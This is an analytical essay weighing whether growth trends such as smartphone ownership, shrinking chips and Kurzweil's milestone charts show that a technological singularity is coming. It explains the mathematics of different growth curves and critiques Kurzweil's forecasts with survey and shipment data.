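# Do smartphone adoption, shrinking devices and medical machines show that a technological singularity is coming?

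## What a singularity is, and which growth curves lead to one

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future period in which technology changes so fast that past trends no longer help predict what comes next. Mathematicians were discussing a similar idea in the 1950s. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil later popularized it, Vinge in a 1993 essay and Kurzweil in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

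Much of the popular case for a singularity rests on growth curves. For decades, engineers have fitted more and smaller parts onto computer chips, and the price of a calculation has fallen. Smartphones have spread to most of the world within a generation. Surgeons implant machines that do the work of failing organs or carry signals from the brain to a computer. Kurzweil and others see such developments as signs of a single acceleration, which they project forward to a time when it transforms human life. To judge that view, we need to know what a singularity would be and what kind of growth curve could lead to one.

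### The senses of the word

Part of the trouble is that "singularity" has many meanings. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine, including accelerating change, a crisis of growing complexity and the point when growth begins to slow. Arguments from trends mostly rely on four of them.

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense is one sentence in an obituary, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing, about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. That progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. Ulam was recording an impression of pace and gave no date, measured quantity or mechanism, so the sentence is a weak basis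 for a forecast.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) proposed a mechanism for a singularity. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now call this loop recursive self-improvement. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, which didn't happen. But his argument doesn't depend on that date or on trends such as smartphone adoption, because it concerns what one particular kind of machine could do.

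In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described the singularity as a limit of prediction, a point "where our models must be discarded" because minds greater than human ones would be driving events. He saw several routes to such minds. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks together with their users might. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users themselves counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. The interface route is relevant to consumer devices. Among the projects Vinge recommended were interfaces that would give people access to computers and networks without tying them to one spot, as smartphones now do.

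Vinge also relied on a trend. Largely because computer hardware had improved along a steady curve, he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. If the singularity was not going to happen, he expected hardware performance to begin levelling off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design work needed to sustain the curve. This prediction makes his version easier to check than Ulam's. He thought that without superhuman intelligence, progress would bring only "a glut of technical riches". By his definition, ever better phones and artificial limbs are not a singularity, however quickly they arrive, unless they make their users superhumanly intelligent. Kurzweil's 2005 definition, which Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes, is looser. It requires only a period of technological change so rapid and deep that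 it transforms human life irreversibly.

Mathematicians use the word differently again. A formula has a mathematical singularity where the quantity it describes goes to infinity at a finite date. The expression 4/(4 − t), for example, grows without limit as t rises towards 4, and has no value when t equals 4. Sandberg notes that few if any writers find infinite progress plausible, and he complains that the shared name has led critics to dismiss the technological singularity as physically impossible. His complaint is fair, because technology could change too fast for anyone to forecast while every measurable quantity stayed finite. A growth formula with a mathematical singularity has to stop fitting at some point before the date in question, but it doesn't show what happens instead, which might be a transformation or a slowdown.

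### Four kinds of growth curve

In a simple growth curve, a quantity's speed of growth depends on its current level. Let A be the quantity, dA/dt its speed of growth, and k a positive constant.

**Exponential growth** follows the rule

dA/dt = kA

with the solution A(t) = A₀eᵏᵗ, where A₀ is the starting level. Money at a fixed rate of interest behaves this way if the interest stays in the account. The doubling time is about 0.69/k and never changes. Exponential growth does accelerate in the everyday sense, since each year adds more than the year before. Yet no date on the curve is special. Any stretch of it looks like any other once one rescales the vertical axis, so the "knee" at which the line seems to shoot upwards moves whenever somebody redraws the chart with a later end date.

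**Logistic growth** adds a ceiling, K:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

While A is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is nearly exponential. Growth is fastest when A reaches half the ceiling, then slows until the curve is almost flat, which gives the S shape. Ceilings are common because growth uses up resources. Sandberg points out that even if a civilisation expanded into space at the speed of light, the volume it could reach would grow only with the cube of time, which any exponential eventually overtakes. He is less sure that knowledge or culture must meet such a limit.

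To see how early an observer could tell an exponential curve from a logistic one, suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every period. Compare it with two logistic curves that have the same starting value and the same k, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other with a ceiling of 1,000.

| Periods elapsed | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
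| 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 24 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 56 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91 | 506 |

After three periods, the exponential stands at 8 and the lower logistic curve at about 7.5, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. After seven periods, they stand at 128 and 56, and the difference is clear. Comparing the two logistic curves is more troubling for forecasters, because a tenfold difference in the ceiling changes the value after three periods by only about 6 percent. Early data therefore contain very little information about where growth will stop, and an exponential curve would fit the first few doublings well whether growth was exponential or logistic.

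**Hyperbolic growth** is faster than exponential:

dA/dt = kAʳ, with r greater than 1

Here the speed of growth rises more than proportionally with the quantity. When r is 2, twice the quantity grows four times as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. Population models can produce this pattern. In economist Michael Kremer's model, which Sandberg describes, a larger population has more people who can advance technology, and better technology supports a larger population. Together, these effects make population grow at a rate proportional to its square. A well-known 1960 formula for world population was also hyperbolic.

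*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) retells an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff devised in 1985. In it, machines take over the research that makes computers faster, so each doubling of computer speed doubles the speed of the researchers and halves the time until the next doubling. If one doubling takes 2 years, the next takes 1 year and the one after that takes 6 months. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which approaches 4 but never exceeds it, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This growth follows the formula given earlier, A = 4/(4 − t). The quantity starts at 1, reaches 2 after two years, 4 after three years and 8 after three and a half, and has no value at four years. If the doubling time stayed at 2 years, the quantity would be 4 after four years and 32 after ten, and it would keep doubling forever without becoming infinite at any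 date.

**Doubly exponential growth** lies between these cases. Its rule is

dA/dt = A log A

where log is the natural logarithm, and its solution is A(t) = A₀ raised to the power eᵗ, so that the exponent itself grows exponentially. From a start of 2 the quantity reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. It overtakes every ordinary exponential. But at every date, however late, it is still finite.

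This last curve breaks an inference that people easily make, from "faster than exponential" to "infinite by a certain date". Ord gives the exact condition. Write the growth rule in general form as dA/dt = f(A), and suppose that f(A) stays positive, so that growth never halts on the way up. At level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). The time needed to climb from the starting level to infinity is the sum of all those small times:

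t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

The curve has a mathematical singularity at t* exactly when the integral is finite. The integral is finite for kAʳ with r above 1, but it grows without limit for A log A.

Growth can outrun any exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. Suppose the nth doubling of a quantity lasts 2/n years, so that successive doublings last 2 years, 1 year, 8 months and 6 months. A thousand doublings take about fifteen years, but the total time grows without limit as doublings are added, so the quantity is still finite at every date. Doubly exponential growth comes close to this pattern. In Solomonoff's series, the doublings last 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, and the quantity reaches infinity after four years. The two series match for the first two doublings and differ by two months at the third, so an observer with three years of data could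 not tell which one was under way.

Ord likewise concludes that no finite set of data can establish or rule out a mathematical singularity without strong assumptions about the form of the growth rule. For example, growth of 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after would look explosive, but the quantity would still be finite at every date if the pattern continued.

He adds that real feedback comes in rounds, and each round takes time because someone or something has to design the new machine, build it and put it to work. If a round can never take less than some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and a mathematical singularity is impossible however much each round contributes. In Solomonoff's series, the twentieth doubling has to take only two minutes, which is too fast for any chip factory. Ord reports that Kurzweil himself preferred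 the doubly exponential rule to the hyperbolic one because he could not see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

### The argument from trends in three steps

According to Eden (2016), writers usually present the case for a singularity by drawing acceleration as an upward-curving line and projecting it forward to a break. This argument depends on three separate claims about an indicator, meaning a measured series, such as smartphone users or transistors per chip, offered as evidence about technology in general.

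1. The indicator accelerates.
2. The indicator stands for technology as a whole.
3. The acceleration will end in a break, after which past trends no longer guide prediction.

Whether progress is accelerating depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly in a straight line when measured in Elo points, the usual rating for chess players. Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. "Accelerating" is also ambiguous, because it can mean exponential growth, which has a constant doubling time, or growth whose doubling time shrinks. It is more useful to ask whether the doubling time of a series has been shrinking, holding steady or lengthening. The doubling time of a logistic curve lengthens as the curve nears its ceiling.

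Whether an indicator represents technology as a whole is harder to settle, because there is no agreed measure of technology to compare it with. The percentage of people who own a device is a poor candidate because it cannot rise above 100, so its growth has to slow down regardless of what inventors do. Computing power is a better candidate, since engineers and scientists use computers to develop other things. Even an indicator that went to infinity might mean little. Ord gives the example of the average time a machine runs between failures, which becomes infinite if the machine becomes perfectly reliable, even if its success rate has only risen from about 99.9 percent to 100. The infinity comes from the choice of measure, and the machine may be no better at anything else.

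The inference to a break seems to me the weakest part of the argument, because an exponential trend that continues can still be predicted from past data. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on artificial intelligence, noticed a related conflict among believers in the singularity. Some of them extend Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to 2099, well beyond the arrival of machines cleverer than people. This contradicts the strong form of Vinge's view, that nobody can predict what happens after that arrival. It also contradicts Good's explosion, because machines that think at the speed of transistors should make progress depart from the old curve.

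A break can happen without acceleration. Sandberg formalises a sketch of Yudkowsky's in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line while human intelligence stays constant. For a long time the machines are far below people and their progress attracts little notice. Then they pass through the fairly narrow range of human ability and rise above it. Human affairs might change profoundly at that point, even though machine intelligence has grown at the same rate throughout.

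A more reasonable version of the trend argument, close to what Vinge wrote in 1993, uses the trend only to estimate when a threshold will be crossed, such as hardware matching the power of a human brain. A separate argument explains why life afterward would be unpredictable. This version does not require growth to become infinite, or even a shrinking doubling time, but its advocates must name the threshold and explain how the indicator relates to it. Vinge could at least attempt this for computing power, but it is much less obvious what the threshold would be for the number of people who own a smartphone or live with an implant.

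## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and his chart of milestones

Kurzweil has made the fullest argument from trends that a singularity is coming, based on a mechanism he believes has driven both biological evolution and technology. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that forecasters usually assume change will continue at the pace they have recently experienced. He argued that this pace has been rising exponentially since life began, so even sophisticated forecasts greatly underestimate change in the distant future. He restated the argument in his 2005 and 2024 books.

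### How the law works

Kurzweil starts from the fact that people use each generation of tools to build the next. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By the time of *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (Kurzweil, 2004), they were using computers to work out many details of the next generation's design. Progress speeds up because each improvement in tools shortens the work of making the next one.

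Spending is a second cause of acceleration. As computing gets cheaper, people buy more of it and invest more in improving it, so the percentage growth rate itself rises. Kurzweil's evidence is that the amount of computation one unit of money buys, called price-performance, took three years to double at the start of the twentieth century, two years around 1950 and about one year by 2004.

Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve and levels off. But he argues that as a technology matures, investors fund possible successors, one of which is usually already in use somewhere. In the 1950s, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum. They reached that limit by about 1960, when transistors already had a strong market in portable radios. Transistors then began their own S-curve, and Kurzweil holds that a long chain of such curves adds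 up to exponential growth.

The 2001 essay includes a small mathematical model of the first two effects. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and a and b positive constants. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that people gain knowledge at a rate proportional to computing power:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV

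Together these give dW/dt = abW, which is ordinary exponential growth. He then lets total spending on computation, N, grow exponentially as well:

dW/dt = abNW

The solution is doubly exponential. (The formula Kurzweil prints as the solution has an exponent that grows only with the square of time. His fit to the twentieth-century data is a true double exponential.)

The conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Suppose that spending is constant and that quadrupling computing power only doubles the yearly gain in knowledge. Tools still help to build better tools, but knowledge eventually grows with the square of time, and its doubling time keeps increasing. Feedback alone therefore doesn't guarantee exponential growth. Spending can account for a rising growth rate only until N levels off, when the second equation reduces to the first.

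The chain of S-curves also produces exponential growth only if each technology raises the ceiling by a similar factor. If a new technology takes over every decade and each has a ceiling ten times higher than the last, growth averages a factor of ten per decade. If the ceilings instead rise by equal amounts, say 10, 20 and 30, growth is linear over the long run, and it levels off for a while whenever a successor is late. Kurzweil gives a plausible reason why investors look for a successor when a technology matures, but much less reason to expect each successor to improve on the last by a similar factor.

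Kurzweil answers the general worry about limits by arguing that evolution, unlike a population of rabbits in a new habitat, draws on two almost unbounded resources. One is its own improving tools, and the other is the variety of its surroundings, which for technology means human ingenuity and changing markets. He concedes that matter and energy ultimately limit computation, but he doesn't expect anyone to come near that limit this century.

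Kurzweil has also described the law's scope differently over the years. In 2001 he applied it to all of technology and to "any true evolutionary process". In the introduction to *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he applies it to information technologies such as computing, which get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design. The narrower version is easier to defend, but it supports a forecast about life in general only if information technology takes over most other fields, as he expects.

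### Where 2029 and 2045 come from

Kurzweil's two famous dates rest mainly on the falling cost of computation. In 2001 he estimated the computing power of a human brain by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. That makes 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and he projected that $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023. He noted that an error in the brain estimate would hardly move the date. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, an estimate wrong by a factor of a thousand shifts the date by only ten years.

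Kurzweil's argument also depends on software, since he agrees that a computer with the brain's raw power would not automatically think like a person. He expected engineers to learn the rest by studying the brain and copying its methods. In Big Think's interview *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he said they would finish reverse-engineering it by 2029. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* reports that he also gives 2029 as the date for an AI to pass a valid Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. The research group AI Impacts notes that Kurzweil argues software will develop fast in some sense, but doesn't compare its pace with that of hardware or measure it in years. So the curve may show when the hardware will be cheap enough, but the claim that the software will be ready by then is a separate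 judgement.

Kurzweil sets a much higher threshold for 2045, writing that the machine intelligence created in that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. The date roughly follows from his computing curve. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of all human brains by about 2049. A billion times as much would then cost a trillion dollars, which the world could conceivably spend in a year.

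Nothing in the curve justifies setting the threshold for the singularity at a billion, though. If computing power doubled annually, a threshold of a million would bring the date forward by about ten years. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil describes the singularity as people merging with AI and gaining millions of times the computing power of their brains. The earlier threshold concerns humanity's total and the 2024 figure concerns an individual's gain, yet the date is 2045 for both.

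Kurzweil doesn't expect a mathematical singularity at that date or any other. In 2001 he wrote that growth rates would "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large", and in 2024 he called the word "singularity" a metaphor for people's inability to comprehend such a radical change. He thinks unenhanced people would experience a sudden break even though the curve had none. This position is consistent, but his prediction of a break rests on a claim about human understanding and not on the curve.

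### Twenty thousand years of progress in a century

Kurzweil also makes a claim about technology as a whole, that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He assumes that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. The Long Now Foundation's *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), a summary of one of his talks, adds a second figure of 10,000 years' worth of progress in the next 90 years, which makes it possible to reconstruct the sum. Suppose that progress runs at twice the starting rate throughout the first decade, four times in the second, and so on up to 1,024 times in the tenth. The century then holds

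10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460

years of progress. The first nine decades contribute 10,220 of them and the last decade contributes 10,240.

This way of adding overstates the total, because it credits each decade with the rate reached at its end. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800 years. The doubling time matters far more. With a doubling every twenty years, the same method gives only 1,240 years of progress, so a forecaster who mistakes a twenty-year doubling for a ten-year one overstates the century's progress more than sixteenfold. Kurzweil thinks the acceleration is itself accelerating, which would raise the figures further.

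The same assumption oddly implies that, if the rate of progress doubled every decade in the twentieth century, the 1990s alone produced roughly as much progress as the previous ninety years, which included the aeroplane, antibiotics, television, nuclear power and the computer. Kurzweil estimated that the whole century's progress would have taken 20 to 25 years at the rate of 2000. He also expected 100 years of progress at that rate in the 25 years after his essay, a period that ended in January 2026. By his figures, that period should have brought four or five times as much progress as the entire twentieth century.

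That is very hard to believe, even allowing for smartphones and recent AI. It is also hard to refute, because Kurzweil's unit of progress is the "paradigm shift", or fundamental change of approach, and people can disagree endlessly about what counts as one. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, for instance, thinks progress has slowed. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), he compared his life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, most vaccines and all antibiotics, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent. Nordmann was born in 1956 and thought the inventions of his lifetime, including computers, had made a far smaller difference. One reader replied with dozens of changes since about 1957, from pocket calculators to magnetic resonance imaging. Apart from the figure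 for child mortality, the two had no common measure to appeal to.

### The milestones chart

Kurzweil attempted such a measure in his 2005 book with a chart called *Countdown to Singularity*. Each point is a major event. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. The events run from early traces of life, through the first mammals and stone tools, to agriculture, writing, the wheel and the computer. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten, and the chart can show both billions of years and decades. The points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present. Kurzweil reads this as evidence that a single acceleration runs through evolution and technology.

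The blogger Kevin Drum, who accepted most of Kurzweil's thesis, noticed that the line on the chart stopped about thirty years before the book came out. In the Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he extended the line to the previous month and found that revolutionary inventions should have been about a week apart by then. Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend a chart with two logarithmic axes. He said the chart's only purpose was to show that change had accelerated in the past.

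His reply is correct, but it means he can't use the chart to justify the 20,000 years or the date of 2045. On the chart's line, the gap between events is roughly a fixed fraction of the time before the present. The pace therefore doubles between 2,000 and 1,000 years ago, doubles again by 500 years ago, and keeps doubling over shorter and shorter intervals. This is hyperbolic growth, with a mathematical singularity at whatever moment the chart maker calls the present. Kurzweil doesn't expect such a singularity. The chart doesn't support a steady doubling every decade either, since on this line the pace took a decade to double only once, between 20 and 10 years before the present.

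It is also suspicious that the line runs down to the chart maker's own time. Discussing Drum's extended chart in his Technium essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, first posted in 2006, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, the singularity would have seemed to be happening then. The argument assumes that Franklin would have made his own list of events, as he surely would have, with more from his own century than a modern author would choose. It doesn't quite work if he had to use today's list and stop at 1800, because the gaps between events would still be wide at that point.

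A 2006 blog post, *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts*, makes this point. Someone writing in 1600 would have found as many momentous events in the preceding century as we find in the twentieth. Today's list makers reduce that century to "the Reformation" but list radio, television, flight, transistors and the internet separately for their own. If a list maker spreads events evenly along a logarithmic timeline, with about as many between 1,000 and 100 years ago as between 100 and 10 years ago, each event is older than the next by the same factor. The gap between two neighboring events is then a fixed fraction of the older one's age. A chart of the gaps will therefore show Kurzweil's straight line, whatever the events are.

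The following invented list, which a person might make of recent events in their own life, has the same property.

| Event | Time before present | Time to next event |
|---|---|---|
| Moved to the city | 30 years | 20 years |
| Bought a house | 10 years | 7 years |
| Changed jobs | 3 years | 2 years |
| Adopted a dog | 12 months | 8 months |
| Bought a bicycle | 120 days | 80 days |
| Gave a dinner party | 40 days | 27 days |
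| Went to the dentist | 13 days | 9 days |
| Mended a tap | 4 days | – |

The gap after each event is about 67 to 70 percent of the time from that event to the present, so the points form a nearly straight line on two logarithmic axes. Extending the line a little further would imply that this person will soon live through several major events an hour. Their life has not sped up, but they remember last week in detail and have forgotten or merged nearly all the dinner parties and dental appointments of the past thirty years. In ten years they will have forgotten this tap too, and a new list will again seem to accelerate towards the day they write it.

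The axes force recent points to sit low on the chart, because an event that happened ten years ago can't have been followed by a gap of more than ten years if the next event is already on the list. The axes alone don't create the slope, since old points could sit low too, and a list with exactly one event per year would give a horizontal line. But hardly anyone who makes such a list divides the distant past as finely as the last century.

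The biologist PZ Myers objected to Kurzweil's choice of milestones in the distant past, which include the appearance of mammals, primates and humans. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Is the Singularity Near?* (2011), Myers replied that biologists could find similar divisions in the ancestry of cows, which would have kept pace with primates for billions of years, and asked whether cows were heading for the singularity too. If Kurzweil answered that only one lineage counts because it alone produced advanced technology, he would be choosing milestones by looking back from the outcome and leaving out branches that led elsewhere.

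### What the fourteen lists add

Kurzweil knew that people suspected him of choosing points to fit the line. Kurzweil (2006) explained that he answered them by using fourteen lists from other people and reference works, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History. The compilers weren't trying to prove or disprove his point, and most of them didn't discuss acceleration. They disagreed about dates such as when language and agriculture began, which scatters the points somewhat, but the points still roughly follow the line.

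This is a good answer to the charge that Kurzweil hand-picked the events, but the lists are less independent than he suggests. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis had collected them for two articles of his own. In *The Singularity Myth*, a review of Kurzweil's book, Modis (2006) complained that Kurzweil had neither checked the data nor estimated their uncertainty. One of the fourteen lists had come without dates, so Modis supplied them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. He had said clearly in his articles that these two were not independent, and he thought the other twelve had heavily biased both. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Only Sagan's list covered the whole span from the Big Bang to the internet with its own dates. Kurzweil also added a fifteenth list, the average of thirteen of the others.

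The main problem is a bias that all the compilers share, which would remain even if the fourteen lists were perfectly independent. Combining more lists only averages out individual quirks. The compilers all looked back from roughly the same date, knew recent history best and were interested in the events that led to their own society. Lists from 1600 or 1800 would provide a better test. If the milestones on those lists also got closer together towards the compilers' own day, the pattern would have more to do with how people make lists than with technology. If the gaps stayed wide up to the end, Kurzweil would have a stronger case.

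Still, at least some of the acceleration appears real. The early stages of stone tools and fire lasted tens of thousands of years, and no reasonable choice of events would make technological change look as fast then as in the twentieth century. The blogger behind the 2006 proof suspects that population growth explains most of the speed-up of the past two thousand years, with selection bias playing a smaller part. But acceleration driven by population growth should fade as that growth slows, unless something else, such as AI, takes over inventing. The chart can't separate these explanations, and it is least reliable for the last few decades, which matter most to a forecast for 2045.

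Modis himself thinks instead that the milestones follow an S-curve and that major changes will soon become less frequent. He looked at three past cases of growth and found that they were at 3 to 28 percent of their eventual ceiling when they first seemed explosive. From this he concludes that any curve that looks explosive today will grow less than a hundredfold further. This isn't very convincing, because he argues in the same review that nobody can say rigorously where an exponential starts to look explosive. Also, one of the three cases, Moore's law, hadn't reached its ceiling, so he had to guess it.

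In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update with twenty more years of data, Modis notes that an exponential trend would have produced new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, whereas his own curve put the next one around 2033. He saw none in those years and counted this against Kurzweil. Yet Kurzweil's 2024 introduction lists smartphones, machines that mastered the game of Go and large language models among the breakthroughs since 2005, and someone sympathetic to his view could easily count three milestones there. The freedom to choose which events count therefore undermines this test as well as Kurzweil's chart.

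A useful test needs a quantity that can be counted without first deciding which inventions are important, and it should plot that quantity against ordinary calendar time. Kurzweil made much the same point when he wrote to Drum that time should be on a linear axis for projecting the trend forward. He pointed to another of his charts, which shows how long technologies from the telephone to the mobile phone took to reach mass use.

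## Smartphone adoption

Some people cite the rapid growth in smartphone users as evidence that a singularity is coming. Kurzweil makes a broader claim, using his chart of adoption times to argue that each new technology spreads faster than the one before. The first claim is easier to check because pollsters have tracked smartphone ownership since 2011.

### The number of users

In May 2011 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that 35 percent of US adults owned a smartphone. By June 2026 the figure was 91 percent, according to its report *Americans’ Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026). The growth rates below are calculated from Pew's figures for separate periods between those dates.

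| Period | Share owning a smartphone | Points gained per year | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2011 to May 2013 | 35% to 56% | 10.5 | 26% |
| May 2013 to May 2016 | 56% to 70% | 4.7 | 8% |
| May 2016 to February 2019 | 70% to 81% | 4.0 | 5% |
| February 2019 to February 2021 | 81% to 85% | 2.0 | 2% |
| February 2021 to June 2024 | 85% to 91% | 1.8 | 2% |
| June 2024 to June 2026 | 91% to 91% | 0 | 0% |

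Results vary by several points from one survey to the next, and Pew switched from telephone interviews to web and postal questionnaires in 2023, so the middle rows are approximate. The overall slowdown is far too large for either problem to explain.

Growth in smartphone ownership was certain to slow because the share of adults who own one cannot exceed 100 percent. At 35 percent, the share had room for only one and a half more doublings, and once it passed 50 percent in early 2013, it could not double again.

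A forecaster in May 2013 who extended Pew's figures of 35 and 56 percent exponentially would have predicted smartphone ownership of about 113 percent in May 2016. A logistic curve through the same two points, with a ceiling of 100 percent, would have given 82 percent. Pew found 70 percent, 12 points below the logistic forecast, perhaps because the remaining adults were harder to win over. Even in 2026, 79 percent of adults aged 65 and over and 80 percent of adults in households earning less than $30,000 own a smartphone, compared with 97 percent of adults under 50.

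The real ceiling may also be well below 100 percent. Pew Research Center's *What we know about internet use, smartphone ownership and digital divides* (2026) shows that home broadband rose from 1 percent of US adults in March 2000 to 51 percent in September 2007, but peaked at 80 percent in 2023 and slipped to 78 percent by 2025. Smartphones are probably part of the reason, since 16 percent of adults own one but have no broadband at home. Nobody could have predicted this plateau from the broadband curve in 2007, the year the iPhone went on sale.

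Global figures are patchier. A Living Library collection of internet statistics put worldwide smartphone growth at 20 percent in 2014, when about 30 percent of mobile users had a smartphone. *Mobile statistics report 2026* (Expanded Ramblings, 2026), a compilation of other firms' numbers, lists 5.78 billion users of mobile phones of any kind in October 2025. That is roughly 70 percent of the world's population, so the number of mobile users can't double again unless the population grows a great deal. The number of smartphone users is smaller and has more room to grow, but it is also limited by population.

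Yearly shipments have no such limit, because people can keep replacing their phones. Shipments peaked at about 1.47 billion in 2016. The research firm IDC expects them to fall 16.7 percent in 2026, the steepest annual drop on record, to just over a billion, more than a quarter below the peak (*Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, 2026). In the third quarter, they fell 22 percent to 255.3 million, by IDC's preliminary count (*Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026*, 2026). The rival firm Omdia has an almost identical count, the lowest for a third quarter since 2013 (*Global Smartphone Shipments Fell 20% in 3Q26*, 2026), but expects a milder fall of 12 percent for the year.

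This collapse is weak evidence that the smartphone boom has ended. Popal, Scarsella and colleagues (2026) reported in *Samsung and Apple Grew in Q1 2026 as Global Smartphone Shipments Decline* that shipments had grown for ten quarters in a row before 2026. Then a shortage of memory chips, which AI systems also need, raised the average price of a phone by more than a quarter. If saturation were the cause, shipments would probably have fallen most in rich countries, where nearly everyone has a smartphone. Instead, Omdia found the steepest fall in Africa, at 39 percent, while North America held up fairly well. In some poorer countries, people who wanted a smartphone had to settle for a basic phone.

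Shipments also depend heavily on how long people keep their phones. If four billion people each replace a phone every three years, they buy 1.33 billion a year. If they wait four years instead, they buy a quarter fewer, one billion a year, although nobody has given up a phone. So the boom in shipments before 2016 and the slump in 2026 are both weak evidence of the pace of technology. The slump does show that information technologies don't always get cheaper together, since demand for one has made another more expensive.

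Explosive growth in users isn't new either. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues in *Technology Feels Like It’s Accelerating* that technological change is no faster now than in some earlier periods. It cites census figures showing that registered motor vehicles in the United States rose from 8,000 in 1900 to 22 million in 1926. The number doubled about every 2.3 years. That growth also had to slow, and cars transformed American life mostly through what people could do with them.

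Kurzweil's 2005 book itself includes a series whose growth slows. It plots American mobile phone subscriptions on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. Subscriptions grew by about 73 percent a year from 1985 to 1990, 45 percent a year from 1990 to 1995, 27 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, and 10 percent in 2002. The totals rise steeply on an ordinary chart, but they took longer and longer to double.

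### The chart of adoption times

Comparing one technology with the next avoids part of this problem, because later inventions can still approach the 100 percent ceiling faster than earlier ones did. Kurzweil considers an invention mass-adopted once a quarter of the population in advanced countries uses it. In a talk, Kurzweil (2006) said that the telephone took half a century to reach a quarter of Americans, while the web took only seven years. He called this trend "better than exponential".

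The chart reached a wider public through The Economist's *Happy birthday world wide web* (2014), which gives adoption times of 46 years for electricity, 35 for the telephone, 26 for television and 7 for the web. According to DeSilver's *Chart of the Week* (2014), the figures came from the website of Kurzweil's book. It isn't clear why the telephone took 35 years in one account and half a century in the other.

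Even if every figure is right, the acceleration is much too slow for Kurzweil's law. The time a technology took to reach a quarter of Americans fell from 35 years for the telephone, which Bell patented in 1876, to 7 years for the web, which became public in 1991. That is a fivefold drop in 115 years, or a halving about every 50 years. Kurzweil claims that the overall rate of progress doubles every ten years. If adoption had sped up that quickly since 1876, a quarter of Americans would have been using the web within five days of its release.

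The later part of the chart, taken alone, gives Kurzweil more support. Television's adoption time of 26 years implies a start in the mid-1920s, and from then until the web, adoption time halved about every 34 years. That is faster than before, as "better than exponential" requires, but still much slower than a halving every ten years. Kurzweil could reply that adoption depends on wages and habits, which change more slowly than machines do. That seems true, but then the chart doesn't measure the speed of invention.

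Adoption times also have a limit, zero, so projecting the chart forward doesn't lead to a singularity. Kevin Kelly pointed out that a straight-line projection ends in instant adoption. In a passage that Technology Liberation Front (2009) quotes, he imagined a personal teleporter in 2100 that everyone alive adopts the year it is introduced.

### When the clock starts

The adoption time depends on the starting date. For the telephone, Elon University lists a basic device by Antonio Meucci in 1849, another by Charles Bourseul in 1854 and Bell's patent in 1876. Telephones went on sale in 1878, according to McGraw-Hill Education's *We've gotta have it* (2013). If the telephone reached a quarter of Americans in 1911, as The Economist's figure implies, it took 33 to 62 years. The web's possible starting dates are closer together. Tim Berners-Lee proposed it in 1989, built it in late 1990 and opened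 it to the public in August 1991, so it took seven to nine years. The telephone was much slower whichever of these dates are used.

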